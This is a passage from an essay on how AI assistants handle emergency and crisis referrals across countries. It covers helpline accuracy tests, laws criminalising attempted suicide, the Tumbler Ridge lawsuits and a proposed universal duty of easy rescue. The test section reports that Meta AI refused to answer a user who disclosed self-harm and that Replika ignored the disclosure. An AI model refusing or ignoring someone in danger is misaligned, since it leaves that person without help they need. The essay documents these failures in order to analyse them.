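Once the software has a location, it usually passes it to the model in the system prompt, a set of instructions that the deployer places before the conversation. Kolt and colleagues propose putting jurisdictional rules there and giving the model a regularly updated legal database to consult as it answers. The deployer's software can also look up the country's current emergency and crisis phone numbers in a list that staff maintain and add them to the prompt.

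A maintained list is safer than the model's memory because phone numbers change. PsyPost's *AI chatbots give inconsistent responses to suicide-related questions, study finds* described a study by the research organisation RAND in which ChatGPT consistently gave an outdated American hotline number instead of 988. The old number still connects callers, but a retired number in another country may not.

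An assistant can give the right emergency number and still give an unclear answer. *Project Riley* (2025) tested a system that combines several language models, and one test involved an emergency in Portugal. Without access to local documents, the system suggested 911 or another local number. With them, it correctly gave 112, but it also told the user to check which country they were in. A frightened person might reasonably take that to mean 112 could be wrong.

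Adapting to local law is harder for a model than giving the local emergency number. *Patients Are Seeking Illicit Drug Advice from AI*, from the Petrie-Flom Center, a health law centre at Harvard, argues that current models generally can't adjust their advice by jurisdiction. For example, the same advice on dosing psilocybin, a hallucinogenic drug, might support legal therapy in Portland, Oregon, but help someone commit a federal crime in Boise, Idaho. A model can repeat an emergency number from one line of text, but to apply French rescue law it would have to judge whether the danger was real and whether a phone call was enough.

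It is also unclear who should have the final say on a user's location. Kolt and colleagues list legislators, courts, developers and users as candidates. Users know best where they are, but a man planning to shoot his colleagues could claim to be in a country with no duty to report. A company could sensibly accept the user's word when choosing a helpline, but not when deciding whether to tell the police.

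### Travellers, masked connections and emergencies abroad

A tourist from Montréal gets chest pain in Lisbon. Her billing address is Canadian, and her connection may look Canadian too if her phone sends its data through her home network. An assistant that relied on either would give her 911 when she needs 112. If she later sued in an EU court, Portuguese law would normally govern a negligence claim, because she suffered the injury in Portugal. If she claimed that the assistant was a defective product, the EU's Rome II Regulation would start with the law of her home, provided the company marketed the assistant there. Québec law could therefore decide her compensation even though she needed a Portuguese ambulance.

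People also hide their location on purpose. Someone may use a virtual private network (VPN), which routes a connection through another country, to get around a censor or hide from a violent partner. A wrong guess can be especially dangerous for these users. Asking which country the user is in would help and wouldn't require a street address, but it takes time that a person with chest pain may not have. The assistant can avoid most of the delay by giving the most likely emergency number, naming its country, and asking the user to correct the country if it is wrong.

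The user's location doesn't help when the person in danger is somewhere else. Suppose a nurse in Manchester writes that her brother in Lagos has just taken an overdose. Her phone, account and network address all correctly place her in England, but an English ambulance can't reach him. The Nigerian emergency number wouldn't help her much either, because short emergency numbers generally don't work from abroad. She needs the full number of a hospital in Lagos, or a neighbour there who can make the call.

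ChatGPT's helpline feature covers part of this. According to eMHIC's *Localized Crisis Helplines Integrated into ChatGPT and Sora*, people can use the helplines on behalf of someone else, but the lines don't replace emergency services. A counsellor could support the nurse while somebody else finds an ambulance. To give the right ambulance number, the software must record both the user's location and the brother's, and use the emergency number for the brother's location.

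### Tests of local crisis numbers

*Chatbots are struggling with suicide hotline numbers* (Hart, The Verge, December 2025) reports the most direct test. Hart, who was in London, told about a dozen chatbots that he was having thoughts of hurting himself and asked for a crisis line. ChatGPT and Gemini gave correct British services at once. When he used a VPN, both gave suitable numbers for the country he had selected, so they were relying on the location of his internet connection and would have given the wrong country's numbers to someone using a VPN to hide their location.

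Most of the others did worse. Claude, Character.AI and DeepSeek gave him American crisis lines, though some added a few international numbers or asked where he was. Meta AI refused to answer and, when he removed the mention of self-harm, gave him resources for Florida. Replika, a companion app, ignored the disclosure and chatted about its name. Three apps built for therapy or mental health support also gave him American numbers. Meta blamed a technical fault and fixed it, and the maker of one of the therapy apps had updated it before he retested it.

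Hart also asked the chatbots where he was, and those from Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic all answered correctly. Yet Meta AI and Claude gave him American services, so those two products did not reliably use the location they had to choose a helpline.

One prompt from one city can't show how often such failures happen, and larger studies mostly haven't measured this. In *Between Help and Harm* (2026), Arnaiz-Rodriguez, Baidal and colleagues sent 2,046 messages to five models three times each, and another model scored the 30,660 responses from 1 (harmful) to 5 (fully appropriate). Average scores ranged from 4.55 for gpt-4o-mini to 4.94 for gpt-5-nano, which often listed helplines by region. The lowest score went to 0.26% of gpt-5-nano's responses and 2.79% of grok-4-fast's.

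Those averages are weaker evidence about local helpline numbers than they seem. The scoring guide in the preprint *Between Help and Harm* (2025) describes an excellent response as one that includes local crisis lines. But the scoring model received only the user's message, its crisis category, the response and the guide. Unless the message mentioned a place, the model had no basis for judging whether a helpline was local, so a response with an American number could score well for a user in Spain. *Between Help and Harm* reports that contacts were commonly generic or American, although the researchers ran the tests outside the United States.

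Smaller tests found more basic failures. In *A Comparison of Responses from Human Therapists and Large Language Model–Based Chatbots*, only three of seven chatbots gave a specific number to a user in crisis, two of them late. When Futurism, a technology news site, posed as suicidal shoppers, Amazon's shopping assistant Rufus often gave wrong numbers.

Good results for a well-known app may not carry over to other products built on the same model. Cantor, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Suicide-Related Responses From AI Chatbots Through Application Programming Interfaces and Consumer-Facing Apps*, put 30 suicide-related questions to five models 100 times each, both through the consumer apps and through the programming interface that deployers build on. For the questions that clinicians considered most dangerous to answer, the models gave a direct answer 4.6% of the time in the apps and 24.8%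 through the interface. The study didn't check local helpline numbers, but ChatGPT's localised helplines appear as messages in the product, so a small company building on the model would probably have to add its own.

None of these studies compares ambulance and police phone numbers country by country. The best-tested cases are ones like a suicidal user in London, while there has been almost no testing of cases like a man with chest pain in Lagos.

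### Countries that punish attempted suicide

Even a perfect list of numbers leaves the worst problem for this approach, which is that local law may treat the person in danger as a criminal. UnitedGMH's *How to Advocate for Suicide Decriminalisation* (2025), a guide by the campaign group United for Global Mental Health, listed 24 countries where suicide and attempted suicide were crimes in September 2025:

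- Africa: The Gambia, Malawi, Nigeria, Sierra Leone, Somalia, South Sudan, Sudan, Tanzania and Uganda.
- Asia and the Middle East: Afghanistan, Bangladesh, Brunei, Jordan, the Maldives, Myanmar, Qatar, Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates.
- The Caribbean: the Bahamas, Grenada, St Lucia, and Trinidad and Tobago.
- The Pacific: Papua New Guinea and Tonga.

Pakistan has since rejoined the countries that criminalise attempted suicide, bringing the total to 25. suicide-decrim.network's *Country Progress*, a tracker linked to the helpline association LifeLine International, also counts 25, and lists another 27 countries where the law is unclear. The International Association for Suicide Prevention's *Policy Position on the Decriminalisation of Attempted Suicide* (2026) gives the usual penalty as one to three years in prison, a fine, or both, and describes the recent changes.

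| Country | Recent change | Position in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | Repeal took effect in 2020 | No longer a crime |
| Guyana | Repealed in 2022 | No longer a crime |
| Ghana | Repealed in 2023 | No longer a crime |
| Malaysia | Repealed in 2023 | No longer a crime |
| India | New criminal code dropped the general offence in 2024 | General offence abolished |
| Kenya | High Court held the offence unconstitutional in January 2025 | Parliament has not yet repealed it |
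| Pakistan | Repealed in 2022; a religious court restored the penalties in May 2026 | Appeal pending |
| Jordan | New offence of attempting suicide in a public place, 2022 | A crime |
| Nigeria | Cabinet approved decriminalisation in August 2026 | A crime until parliament acts |

In the case of the nurse's brother in Lagos, Nigerian law makes his attempt a crime, but that alone doesn't oblige a foreign company to report him. It does change the effect of every response that involves the authorities. If the company calls the police to rescue him, it also reports an offence. If he had been using the assistant himself, the chat log would amount to a written confession, and a company committed to following local law would have little reason to withhold it from the police.

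The offence also harms people who are never arrested. IASP describes accounts in which fear of arrest affected whether anyone called an ambulance and whether survivors told doctors the truth about their injuries. Testimony from countries including Ghana and Kenya describes police at hospital bedsides and people being detained while still unwell. Such testimony is limited, which IASP attributes to the law, because people who risk prosecution can't speak safely.

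Seeking help can also create legal risks in emergencies other than suicide. Someone who calls an ambulance for a friend's heroin overdose may be admitting to a drug offence, and only some places protect callers from prosecution. In a country that punishes homosexuality, a woman who reports a beating by her girlfriend risks arrest herself.

The evidence is against the argument that local laws punishing suicide attempts protect people by deterring them. IASP cites a comparison of 20 countries that punish attempts with 20 similar countries that don't, which found no substantial evidence of lower suicide rates where attempts were a crime. A study of 171 countries found that such laws were associated with higher rates. Neither study can establish what causes the rates, and concealment distorts the figures in countries that punish attempts. But hidden suicides would make the recorded rates in those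 countries too low, so concealment can't explain why the studies found no benefit.

Local rules therefore fail to protect the person in danger in at least 25 countries, in one of the most common emergencies that assistants encounter. The claim that people are entitled to their community's rules is also weaker here, because the brother gains nothing from rules that expose him to prosecution.

### Using local facts without adopting every local rule

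The natural reply is that the assistant can use the local emergency number, language and opening hours without accepting that a suicidal person is a criminal. OpenAI's promises to Canada after the Tumbler Ridge shooting are consistent with this approach. According to BetaKit's *OpenAI sets new safety standards following Solomon meeting*, the company agreed to direct people in distress to suitable local support services and described improving how its systems "account for country and community context".

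The reply works well for a gas leak, a stroke or a request for a helpline in London. It is harder to apply in Lagos, because calling a number may put the user at risk if the police answer it or follow the ambulance. The company needs to know who answers, whether hospitals inform the police, and whether a confidential charity line exists. Those are also local facts, so the reply can include them, but they are much harder to collect than a list of numbers. The written law is a poor guide to them. Kenya's offence of attempted suicide remains on the statute book despite the court's ruling, and IASP warns that the police may still enforce it. In Malaysia, the same call now has a different result because the 2023 reforms let crisis officers take a suicidal person into care rather than custody.

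If the company has good information, its assistant should refer a user in Lagos who is thinking about suicide but is in no immediate danger to a confidential helpline or a doctor, and should not suggest calling the police. If the user has already swallowed pills, the assistant should urge him to get to a hospital or call an ambulance at once, because he may die without treatment and many countries that criminalize attempted suicide rarely prosecute it. Company staff who intervene should also try to reach a medical service before calling the police.

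It is less clear whether the assistant should mention the offence. A warning could frighten him out of calling, and these laws do much of their harm by deterring such calls. If the assistant says nothing, he may first learn of the offence from a police officer at his bedside. The best compromise is probably to put treatment first, leave the law out of the urgent message, and answer truthfully if he asks whether the police will come. That means withholding something he might want to know, and someone who gives more weight to his autonomy could reasonably object.

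Accepting the reply also means giving up more of the original argument than it may seem. A company that uses Nigeria's ambulance number but disregards its criminal code is choosing among local rules by a standard that can't come from Nigerian law. Similarly, under Article 26 of Rome II, a court may refuse to apply a foreign rule that is manifestly incompatible with its own country's public policy. But a court gives its reasons publicly and its decisions can be appealed, while a company would make the exception privately, possibly in a system prompt that no user sees. The company should at least publish which local rules it won't follow.

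Even then, the company controls only what the assistant writes and what information its staff volunteer. If the Nigerian police obtain a valid order for a user's chat log and the company has employees in Lagos, refusing to comply could put those employees at risk. Keeping fewer logs would reduce that risk, but laws like Canada's Bill C-34 would give the company a reason to keep more.

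## Following the law of the place where the company is

A company could avoid choosing among local rules by applying the law of its own home to every user. An Irish app would then treat an overdose in Lagos exactly as it treats one in Dublin. The argument has three premises:

1. The company decides whether to act, and it does so where its managers and reviewers work.
2. One known law gives every user the same treatment.
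3. The courts of the company's home can enforce that law.

### Which company, and which place

The premise about decisions fits level 5 well. In June 2025, for example, people at OpenAI reviewed the Tumbler Ridge shooter's account and chose not to call the police. The premise fits levels 1 and 2 less well, because nobody at the company decides on each reply. The developer shaped the model's behaviour months earlier, and a deployer in another country may have added its own instructions.

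A company can also be in several places at once. It might be registered in Delaware, with headquarters in San Francisco, a subsidiary in Dublin and night-shift reviewers in Manila. Large developers are usually groups of companies. *Canadian News Media Companies v OpenAI (Jurisdiction Motion)*, a note from the law firm representing Canadian news publishers, lists six OpenAI companies that the publishers can sue in Ontario. For a duty to rescue, the most relevant place is where the company has people who can read a message and call for help, but unfortunately those jobs are the easiest part of a company to move.

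When the developer and the deployer are in different countries, the duty to rescue can depend on which company is in which country. Suppose a user in Madrid writes that she has swallowed a box of pills, and a French company runs the app on a Californian model. French staff who read her message must get help or risk prison. If instead a Californian company runs the app on a French model, the deployer's staff can see her account, but Californian law imposes no general duty to call anyone. The French developer is subject to a law that does, but it probably can't see the conversation. The user is in the same danger in both cases, and she is unlikely to know which company runs the app and which developed the model.

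If a company did follow home law, the deployer's would be the better choice for levels 3 to 5, because the deployer has the account and the staff. The developer's home law matters more for levels 1 and 2, where the model's training largely determines the reply.

Following home law also makes treatment consistent only among users of the same company's assistant. Two sisters in the same flat in Warsaw could get different help because one uses a French app and the other a Californian one. The company would also still have to follow other places' laws, since China's and New York's chatbot laws apply whatever the company prefers.

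The premise about enforcement is the strongest. Weichel (2026) reported in *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter's chat history* that British Columbia asked OpenAI for the shooter's chat logs and OpenAI refused. A California judge later ordered most of them released. Home courts can also make the company pay. California generally enforces foreign awards of damages, but its statute on foreign judgments excludes fines and penalties, so a French criminal fine might go unpaid if the company had no assets in Europe.

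But a court in California can apply the law of British Columbia or France. The premise about enforcement supports suing a company at home, but it doesn't show that home law should decide the case.

### The dispute over where the Tumbler Ridge suits belong

The victims' families could have sued in British Columbia, where the shooting happened. Instead, they and the 30 plaintiffs who sued in September chose the federal court for the Northern District of California, according to *OpenAI faces 30 new lawsuits from witnesses to mass shooting* (Chiang, 2026).

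British Columbia's government joined them there on 21 September 2026. Its attorney general explained that OpenAI had decided in the United States not to report the account. The province had previously written special statutes to recover public money from tobacco and opioid companies. According to the security writer Sharma (2026) in *B.C. sues OpenAI*, this time it relied on Californian common law, beginning with *Tarasoff*.

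OpenAI wants the lawsuits over the Tumbler Ridge mass shooting to be heard in Canada. It argued in a motion that the victims, police officers, mental-health providers and school officials are in British Columbia, where a Californian court can't compel them to give evidence (MLex (2026), *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada*). It also argued that the province's interest in policing, mental-health treatment, gun rules and schools far outweighs California's general interest in companies based there (Weichel (2026), *OpenAI asks U.S. court to dismiss Tumbler Ridge mass shooting lawsuits*).

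According to McIntyre, the individual plaintiffs replied on 5 November that nearly everyone who had reviewed the account worked in California. They added that British Columbia's wrongful-death rules could limit some families to recovering little more than funeral costs. Those rules mainly compensate relatives for money they lost through the death, and relatives don't usually depend on a twelve-year-old for financial support.

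### How a court decides whether to send a case abroad

OpenAI is relying on *forum non conveniens*, a doctrine that lets a court decline a case it has the power to hear because a court elsewhere is better placed. The defendant must justify moving the case. The law firm Freshfields divides the American test into two steps.

The court first asks whether the foreign court offers an adequate alternative. Canadian courts can clearly hear a negligence claim, and OpenAI could agree to appear there. The families' argument about damages belongs at this step, but the Supreme Court's decision in *Piper Aircraft v. Reyno* (1981) counts against it. In that case, the estates of people killed in a Scottish plane crash sued the American manufacturers in the United States, where the law was more favourable. The Supreme Court held that less favourable law abroad should not normally carry substantial weight,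 except where the remedy is so inadequate that it amounts to no remedy at all.

A parent who can recover only funeral costs has some argument for that exception, but the injured survivors don't, because they could seek ordinary damages in British Columbia.

If the alternative is adequate, the court weighs the private interests of the parties and the public interests of the two places. The first five rows below are the private factors that one federal court used, as listed in Transnational Litigation Blog's *Transnational Employment Disputes and Forum Non Conveniens*. The last two rows are the main public factors.

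| Factor | For British Columbia | For California |
|---|---|---|
| Access to evidence | Police, medical and school records | Reviewers' notes and internal messages |
| Unwilling witnesses | Police, doctors and officials | Current and former OpenAI staff |
| Cost of willing witnesses | Survivors and families live there | The plaintiffs accept the cost of travelling |
| Visiting the scene | The school was there, but its demolition began in the summer | Nothing to visit |
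| Other practical concerns | Related Canadian inquiries | One judge already has the suits |
| Local interest | The deaths, and the province's public services | The conduct of a company based in the state |
| Familiarity with the law | Matters if the province's law governs | Matters if Californian law governs |

The evidence is split between California and Canada because the plaintiffs have to prove two things. They have to show that OpenAI acted carelessly, which depends on what its staff knew and recommended, and most of that evidence is in California. They also have to show that a warning would have prevented the shooting, which depends on what the Canadian police would have done.

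*Piper* also gives less weight to a foreign plaintiff's choice of an American court, because a court can't assume the plaintiff chose it for convenience. And a defendant's home court may still decline a case. In *Pavlovich v. Gaiman*, a woman sued the writer Neil Gaiman in Wisconsin, where he had moved, over events in New Zealand. An appeals court upheld the dismissal. Transnational Litigation Blog's *Seventh Circuit Upholds Dismissal of TVPRA Claims Against Neil Gaiman* notes that Judge Joshua Kolar's opinion for the appeals court treated New Zealand's interest in applying its own law as a reason to leave the case to New Zealand's courts.

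The Tumbler Ridge plaintiffs can distinguish that case because the conduct they complain about happened where OpenAI is based. A better comparison is *Carijano v. Occidental Petroleum* (2011), in which the federal appeals court covering California revived a suit by indigenous Peruvians against a Los Angeles oil company over pollution in the Amazon. The court recognised California's interest in giving people harmed by its companies a place to sue, although one plaintiff was a Californian campaign group.

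The plaintiffs have a slightly better argument for keeping the case in California than OpenAI has for moving it. OpenAI has to show that its home state is the wrong place for the case, and it relies on the interests of a province that is suing it there. The judge, Jacqueline Scott Corley, rejected a similar argument on 3 December, when OpenAI cited British Columbia's privacy law as a reason to keep the chat logs secret. According to The Canadian Press, she noted that nobody from the province had asserted a privacy interest and that the province opposed the secrecy. The legal test for sealing documents is different, so that order is only weak evidence of how she will rule on where the case belongs.

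As of 5 December 2026, Corley had not ruled on where the cases should be heard. If she keeps them, she must still decide which law governs by weighing the interests of the two places. If she sends them away, a court in British Columbia would probably apply the province's law, because Canadian courts normally use the law of the place where the wrong happened. The families could not count on *Tarasoff* there, since Canadian courts have not firmly adopted the duty it established.

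In this dispute, home law may impose a duty, and the company would prefer to be governed by the law of another place. A company that defends home law when it imposes no duty to rescue should also accept it when a family invokes *Tarasoff*.

### The Ontario copyright case

OpenAI took the opposite position about Canada when news publishers sued it in Ontario for using their articles to train its models. It argued that the alleged conduct happened outside Canada (rbs.ca's *Ontario court confirms jurisdiction in OpenAI copyright dispute*) and that the case belonged in an American court.

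The Ontario Superior Court disagreed in 2025, finding that OpenAI's connection with the province was strong enough for it to hear the case and that the United States was not clearly a better place to hear it. National Law Review's *No Office, No Problem* (2026) concluded that American companies can face such suits in Canada even if their servers, employees and headquarters are elsewhere. The Ontario Court of Appeal dismissed OpenAI's appeal on 13 November 2026, according to The Canadian Press' *Court allows news publishers' copyright lawsuit against OpenAI to go ahead* (2026).

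OpenAI's two positions are compatible, because much of the evidence about training a model is in the United States and much of the evidence about the shooting is in British Columbia. But both arguments then depend on where the evidence is, so the company's home has no special status.

The lawyer Barry Sookman (2025), who criticised the ruling for overlooking leading cases on jurisdiction, pointed out that the court had not decided whether Canada's Copyright Act covers what OpenAI did. Similarly, if a Québec court agreed to hear a rescue claim against a Californian company, it would still have to decide whether the Québec charter's duty to help applied to staff in San Francisco.

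### The European Union's country-of-origin rule

European Union law comes closest to applying the law of the company's home country. Under Article 3 of the E-Commerce Directive (2000), each member state must ensure that online service providers established there follow its rules. Other member states may not restrict those providers' services on matters the Directive covers, which include the provider's behavior, the service's content and the provider's liability. A company is established where it actually carries on its business for an indefinite period, and having a server in a country isn't enough to establish it there.

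The Directive lets a country depart from this rule to protect public policy, public health, public security or consumers. But the measure must be proportionate and must target "a given information society service". The country must normally ask the provider's home state to act first. If the home state does too little, the country must notify it and the European Commission before acting. In an urgent case, it can act at once and notify them afterwards.

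The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, interpreted this exception narrowly in *Google Ireland* (case C-376/22, 2023). An Austrian law required large communication platforms, wherever they were based, to let users report illegal content and to publish regular reports on how they handled it. Google, Meta and TikTok, which ran their European services from Ireland, argued that the law couldn't bind them. The Court agreed that a general law for a whole category of services is not a measure against "a given" service. If it were, a provider could face different rules in every member state.

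Suppose France copied section 51 of Canada's bill and required every chatbot to interrupt a suicidal user. After *Google Ireland*, France couldn't impose that law on an app established in Dublin. It could take steps against a particular app whose failures seriously endangered users in France, but it would normally have to ask Ireland to act first.

Whether the rule also blocks France's existing rescue offence is less clear. The Directive covers general rules as well as rules written for online services, which favours the Irish company. But according to its preamble, the Directive does not aim to harmonise criminal law as such, and article 223-6 applies to every passer-by in France. In 2024, in a dispute over age checks on pornographic sites, France's highest administrative court asked the Court of Justice whether the Directive covers general criminal offences.

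A prosecutor might reply that charging one company over one death is a measure against a given service, but *Airbnb Ireland* (2019) weakens that reply. In that French criminal case about estate agents' licences, the Court let Airbnb's Irish company resist the licence requirement because France had not notified the Commission of it. An Irish chatbot company prosecuted in Paris would therefore have a serious defence. A reviewer living in Lyon probably wouldn't, because the Directive protects the freedom to provide an online service, and punishing a man who ignored a dying neighbour hardly restricts that freedom.

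The same rule affects claims for compensation. In *eDate Advertising* (2011), the Court held that a country may apply its own civil law to an online provider from another member state but, unless an exception applies, may not impose stricter requirements than the provider's home law. Suppose a woman in Lyon died after an Irish company's app failed to respond to her plea for help. Under Rome II, French law would normally govern her family's claim. But the company could argue that the French duty to rescue can't be the basis for liability because it is stricter than anything in Irish law.

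The Directive's protection has two limits. EU-wide duties still apply, so Article 18 of the Digital Services Act requires an Irish hosting service that suspects a planned murder in France to tell the French authorities. The Directive also covers only providers established in the EU, so Kick, the Australian platform under investigation in Paris, could not use this defence unless it ran its service from a member state. A Californian developer with no European office is therefore more exposed to French rescue law than one with a subsidiary in Dublin.

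### Settling where duties are weakest

If a company's location determines its duties, the company can choose them by moving. The EU rule makes this easier, because one office in a member state without a duty to rescue may limit the duties the company owes in the other 26.

Moving a company for this reason would make little sense, however. Taxes, investors and the supply of engineers matter far more than the modest corporate fine for the French rescue offence. According to the Directive's preamble, a country may also act against a provider that aims all or most of its service at that country but settled elsewhere to evade the country's laws. But a global assistant doesn't aim most of its service at any one country, so this safeguard would rarely help.

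Review work is much easier to move than headquarters. A company could hire a contractor in a country with no duty to rescue or report, and the people who read the messages would be under no legal pressure to act. Courts could respond by looking at where managers set the rules for reviewers. This approach would have worked in the Tumbler Ridge cases, where the plaintiffs allege that the company's leadership overruled the reviewers. It would work less well for a missed message that never reached a manager.

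### Exporting one country's rules

Several of the largest AI companies have their headquarters in California, so the home-law approach would make Californian law the rescue law for much of the world. People in Brazil and Canada would have no vote in the legislature that writes it. OpenAI's free-speech defence raises the same concern. If it succeeds, the American constitution will partly determine whether families in a small Canadian town receive compensation.

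The reply that home law governs the company and imposes nothing on users abroad holds for a helpline number but not for a police report, which can lead to a user's arrest. When OpenAI told the FBI about the farmer in Brazil, he faced the consequences under Brazilian law.

The Tumbler Ridge cases support a better reply. The people the objection is meant to protect chose Californian law, and so did their elected government. But they were seeking compensation from a company, and their choice doesn't bind users elsewhere who would object to a foreign company reporting them.

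The objection is harder to answer when the home law is harsh. The United Arab Emirates punishes attempted suicide, so an Emirati company that applied its home law everywhere might treat a suicidal user in London as an offender. If the company ignored that law but followed the country's helpful rules, it would be judging its home law by another standard, as a company does when it refuses to follow Nigeria's law on attempted suicide.

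### A home without a duty to rescue

The most damaging objection is that this rule can leave the person in danger without a right to help. The student in Texas is using an Irish company's app, which runs on a Californian company's model, while her friend lies unconscious in Lyon. Neither Ireland nor California imposes a general duty to rescue, so home law would not require the assistant to help the friend, even though French law requires every bystander in her street to do so.

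A defender of home law could point out that Ireland and California do impose some duties to act, but these mostly concern threats to others or special circumstances. Ireland made it a crime in 1998 to withhold information that might help the police prevent a serious violent offence. California has *Tarasoff*, and the common-law exceptions cover a company that has made the danger worse or has begun to help. These rules don't cover an overdose that the company neither caused nor promised to deal with.

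California's chatbot law seems to fill part of the gap, but it protects only users in California, so it doesn't require a Californian company to refer a suicidal user in Lagos to a crisis service. The company could choose to refer him anyway. This would take little extra work, because the company already has a system for detecting the danger and would mainly need to find a safe Nigerian service.

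## A minimum duty that applies in every country

A Californian company that refers a suicidal user in Lagos to a safe Nigerian service does more than its home law requires. A universal minimum would require such referrals everywhere, and differences between national laws would matter only where a law required more than the minimum.

Almost anyone can agree with such a rule while it stays vague. A version precise enough to test would be:

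1. When a conversation indicates that someone's life may be at risk, the assistant gives basic safety information that fits the danger.
2. It directs the user to emergency or crisis help that can reach the person in danger.
3. It never obstructs a rescue, for example by advising a user to keep a friend's overdose secret or by claiming falsely that an ambulance is coming.
4. No deployer can switch any of this off.

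These are responses at levels 1 and 2. "Someone's life" includes people other than the user, so the assistant would tell the student in Texas how to get an ambulance to her friend in Lyon. The developer would have to train the rule into the model, because a deployer could delete it from a system prompt.

A defender of the minimum duty has to show that moral traditions widely accept a duty of easy rescue, that this help places little burden on the helper, and that no state forbids it.

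### Easy rescue in moral philosophy

The example of a child drowning in a shallow pond comes from *Famine, Affluence, and Morality* (1972) by the Australian philosopher Peter Singer. He offered two general principles to explain why walking past the child is wrong. The stronger one requires people to prevent something bad unless they would have to sacrifice something of comparable moral importance, which could oblige them to give away most of their income. The weaker one lets them stop once they would have to sacrifice anything morally significant.

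The minimum duty needs only the weaker version of Singer's principle, which says we ought to prevent something very bad if we can do so without sacrificing anything morally significant. An assistant sacrifices nothing significant by giving a sentence of safety advice. The duty also relies on Singer's claim that distance makes no moral difference in itself, because an assistant is never physically near the user. A user in Lagos is in just as much danger when the servers are in Oregon.

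The American philosopher T. M. Scanlon defended a similar duty on different grounds. In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), he argued that an act is wrong if every principle permitting it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. A drowning woman could reasonably reject a principle that lets passers-by ignore her to keep their shoes dry. A passer-by has no equally strong objection to having to get wet. Scanlon's rescue principle therefore requires people to prevent something very bad, or relieve someone's dire plight, if they can do so with a slight or even moderate sacrifice.

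Scanlon counted earlier sacrifices towards the limit on what a duty to rescue can demand, so that nobody has to give up everything little by little. That limit could excuse a company from reviewing every conversation, but it would hardly excuse it from giving out helpline numbers.

Another of Scanlon's examples is closer to a chatbot's situation than the pond is. Someone learns during a conversation that she has information that would save the other person a great deal of time and effort. Scanlon thought it would be wrong to withhold it out of indifference. If he is right, the same holds for information that would save a life.

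Singer and Scanlon disagree about much of moral theory, so their agreement here counts for more than agreement between two followers of the same school would. The idea is also much older. In the fourth century BC, the Chinese philosopher Mencius wrote that anyone who saw a child about to fall into a well would feel alarm and pity. The Talmud derives a duty to save a drowning person from the biblical command not to stand idly by a neighbour's blood.

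### What Indians and Americans thought about refusing to help

Philosophers and scriptures are weak evidence of what most people believe. For *Perceptions of Social Responsibilities in India and in the United States* (1990), the psychologists Joan Miller, David Bersoff and Robin Harwood gave Indian and American children and adults short stories in which somebody refuses to help. The stories covered all nine combinations of need (life-threatening, moderately serious or minor) and person in need (the refuser's child, a friend or a stranger). The researchers asked whether the refuser had an obligation to help or whether the decision was the refuser's own business.

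Most people in both India and the United States thought there was an obligation to help when a life was at stake, even if the person was a stranger. Indians and Americans disagreed more as the need became smaller. When the need was minor, Indians still tended to see a duty to help, while Americans tended to see a personal choice, especially if the person in need was a friend or a stranger.

The minimum applies only to danger to life, on which the two groups agreed. But two countries can't represent the world, and people may judge a character in a story more strictly than they judge themselves. The study also doesn't show that people want the law to enforce the duty, though a developer can adopt the minimum as a rule for its own product without that support.

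### What the minimum costs

A detector like the one in the earlier example, which wrongly flagged 1% of users, would show about eight million people a week a helpline number they didn't need. If each of them spent ten seconds reading it, the total would be about 22,000 hours, though each person would lose only those few seconds. The burden is greater if the same person gets the message every evening, and this is the basis of a serious objection to the minimum.

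Meeting this duty requires little of a deployer. If a man tells a recipe app that he has crushing chest pain, the app needs only one off-topic sentence to tell him to call an ambulance. The company's lawyers might worry that this could create a duty of care it wouldn't have if the app had said nothing, under the common-law exception for people who have begun to help. But giving him the right number, without promising what will happen next, leaves him no worse off.

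Keeping emergency and crisis numbers accurate for nearly 200 countries costs more than including them in a reply. Most of the chatbots that Hart tested from London got a simple case wrong. One maintained list could serve every deployer that uses the same model, so it makes sense for the developer to pay for it.

### Whether any state forbids it

Telling someone with chest pain to call an ambulance does not seem to be a crime in any country, though this is hard to prove for every legal system. Privacy laws can restrict levels 4 and 5, but they do not prevent a reply that goes only to the user.

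Laws on professional advice come closer to conflicting with the minimum duty. Illinois passed a law in 2025 that bars AI systems from providing therapy. A chatbot that gives a suicidal user in Chicago the number for the 988 crisis line isn't treating her, so it can follow both the Illinois law and the minimum duty.

A harder case is a woman who is bleeding heavily after an abortion in a country that bans it. Urging her to get to a hospital immediately is ordinary emergency advice, but if the assistant explained how to take more pills, a prosecutor might accuse the company of assisting an offence. The claim that no state forbids the help is plausible if the assistant gives only "basic safety information", and becomes less plausible as it adds more detail.

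A legal referral can still expose the user to arrest, as it can for a survivor of attempted suicide in Nigeria. The second part of the rule therefore requires help that can reach the person, and in Nigeria a police number would often be the wrong choice.

### The duty to rescue at sea

International law already contains something like a universal duty to rescue. Article 98 of the UN Convention on the Law of the Sea (1982) obliges every member state to require captains of ships flying its flag to help anyone found at sea in danger of being lost. Captains who learn that people are in distress and need help must also go to them as fast as possible, as far as can reasonably be expected. Neither duty requires captains to put the ship, crew or passengers in serious danger.

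The International Convention for the Safety of Life at Sea (SOLAS) began as a response to the sinking of the *Titanic*. When captains learn from any source that people are in distress at sea, it requires them to help if they can, whatever those people's nationality or status. A captain who can't help, or considers it unreasonable or unnecessary, must record the reason in the ship's log. AI companies could similarly record their reasons when they decide not to refer a case to the police.

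SOLAS also forbids a ship's owner or charterer to stop the captain from making a decision the captain judges necessary for safety of life at sea. This is the best precedent for the fourth part of the minimum. A deployer pays for the model and chooses its tasks, much as a charterer pays for the ship and chooses its route, but it has no better reason to insist that the model ignore an overdose than a charterer has to order the captain to sail past a drowning man, which SOLAS doesn't allow.

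The rules on rescue at sea apply through the law of the country where a ship is registered, but they avoid the gap that home-country law leaves for AI companies. An owner may register a ship in Panama or Liberia to save money, but the ship must still help people in the water, because both countries have accepted the same duty. A treaty on AI assistants could likewise set the same duty for companies in Ireland and California.

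No such treaty exists for AI assistants, and the comparison with a ship's captain has limits. A captain may be the only person within a hundred miles, while a chatbot user can often call someone else. But the captain must divert a ship, which takes far more time and effort than writing a line of text.

A duty to rescue works less well when nobody will take over from the rescuer. In 2001 the Norwegian freighter *Tampa* rescued more than 400 people from a sinking boat, and Australia refused to let them land. Captains who expect to be kept out of port have a reason not to stop. Similarly, an assistant's referral doesn't help if nobody answers the crisis line, and no rule for assistants can fix that.

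### Why the right to life doesn't settle the matter

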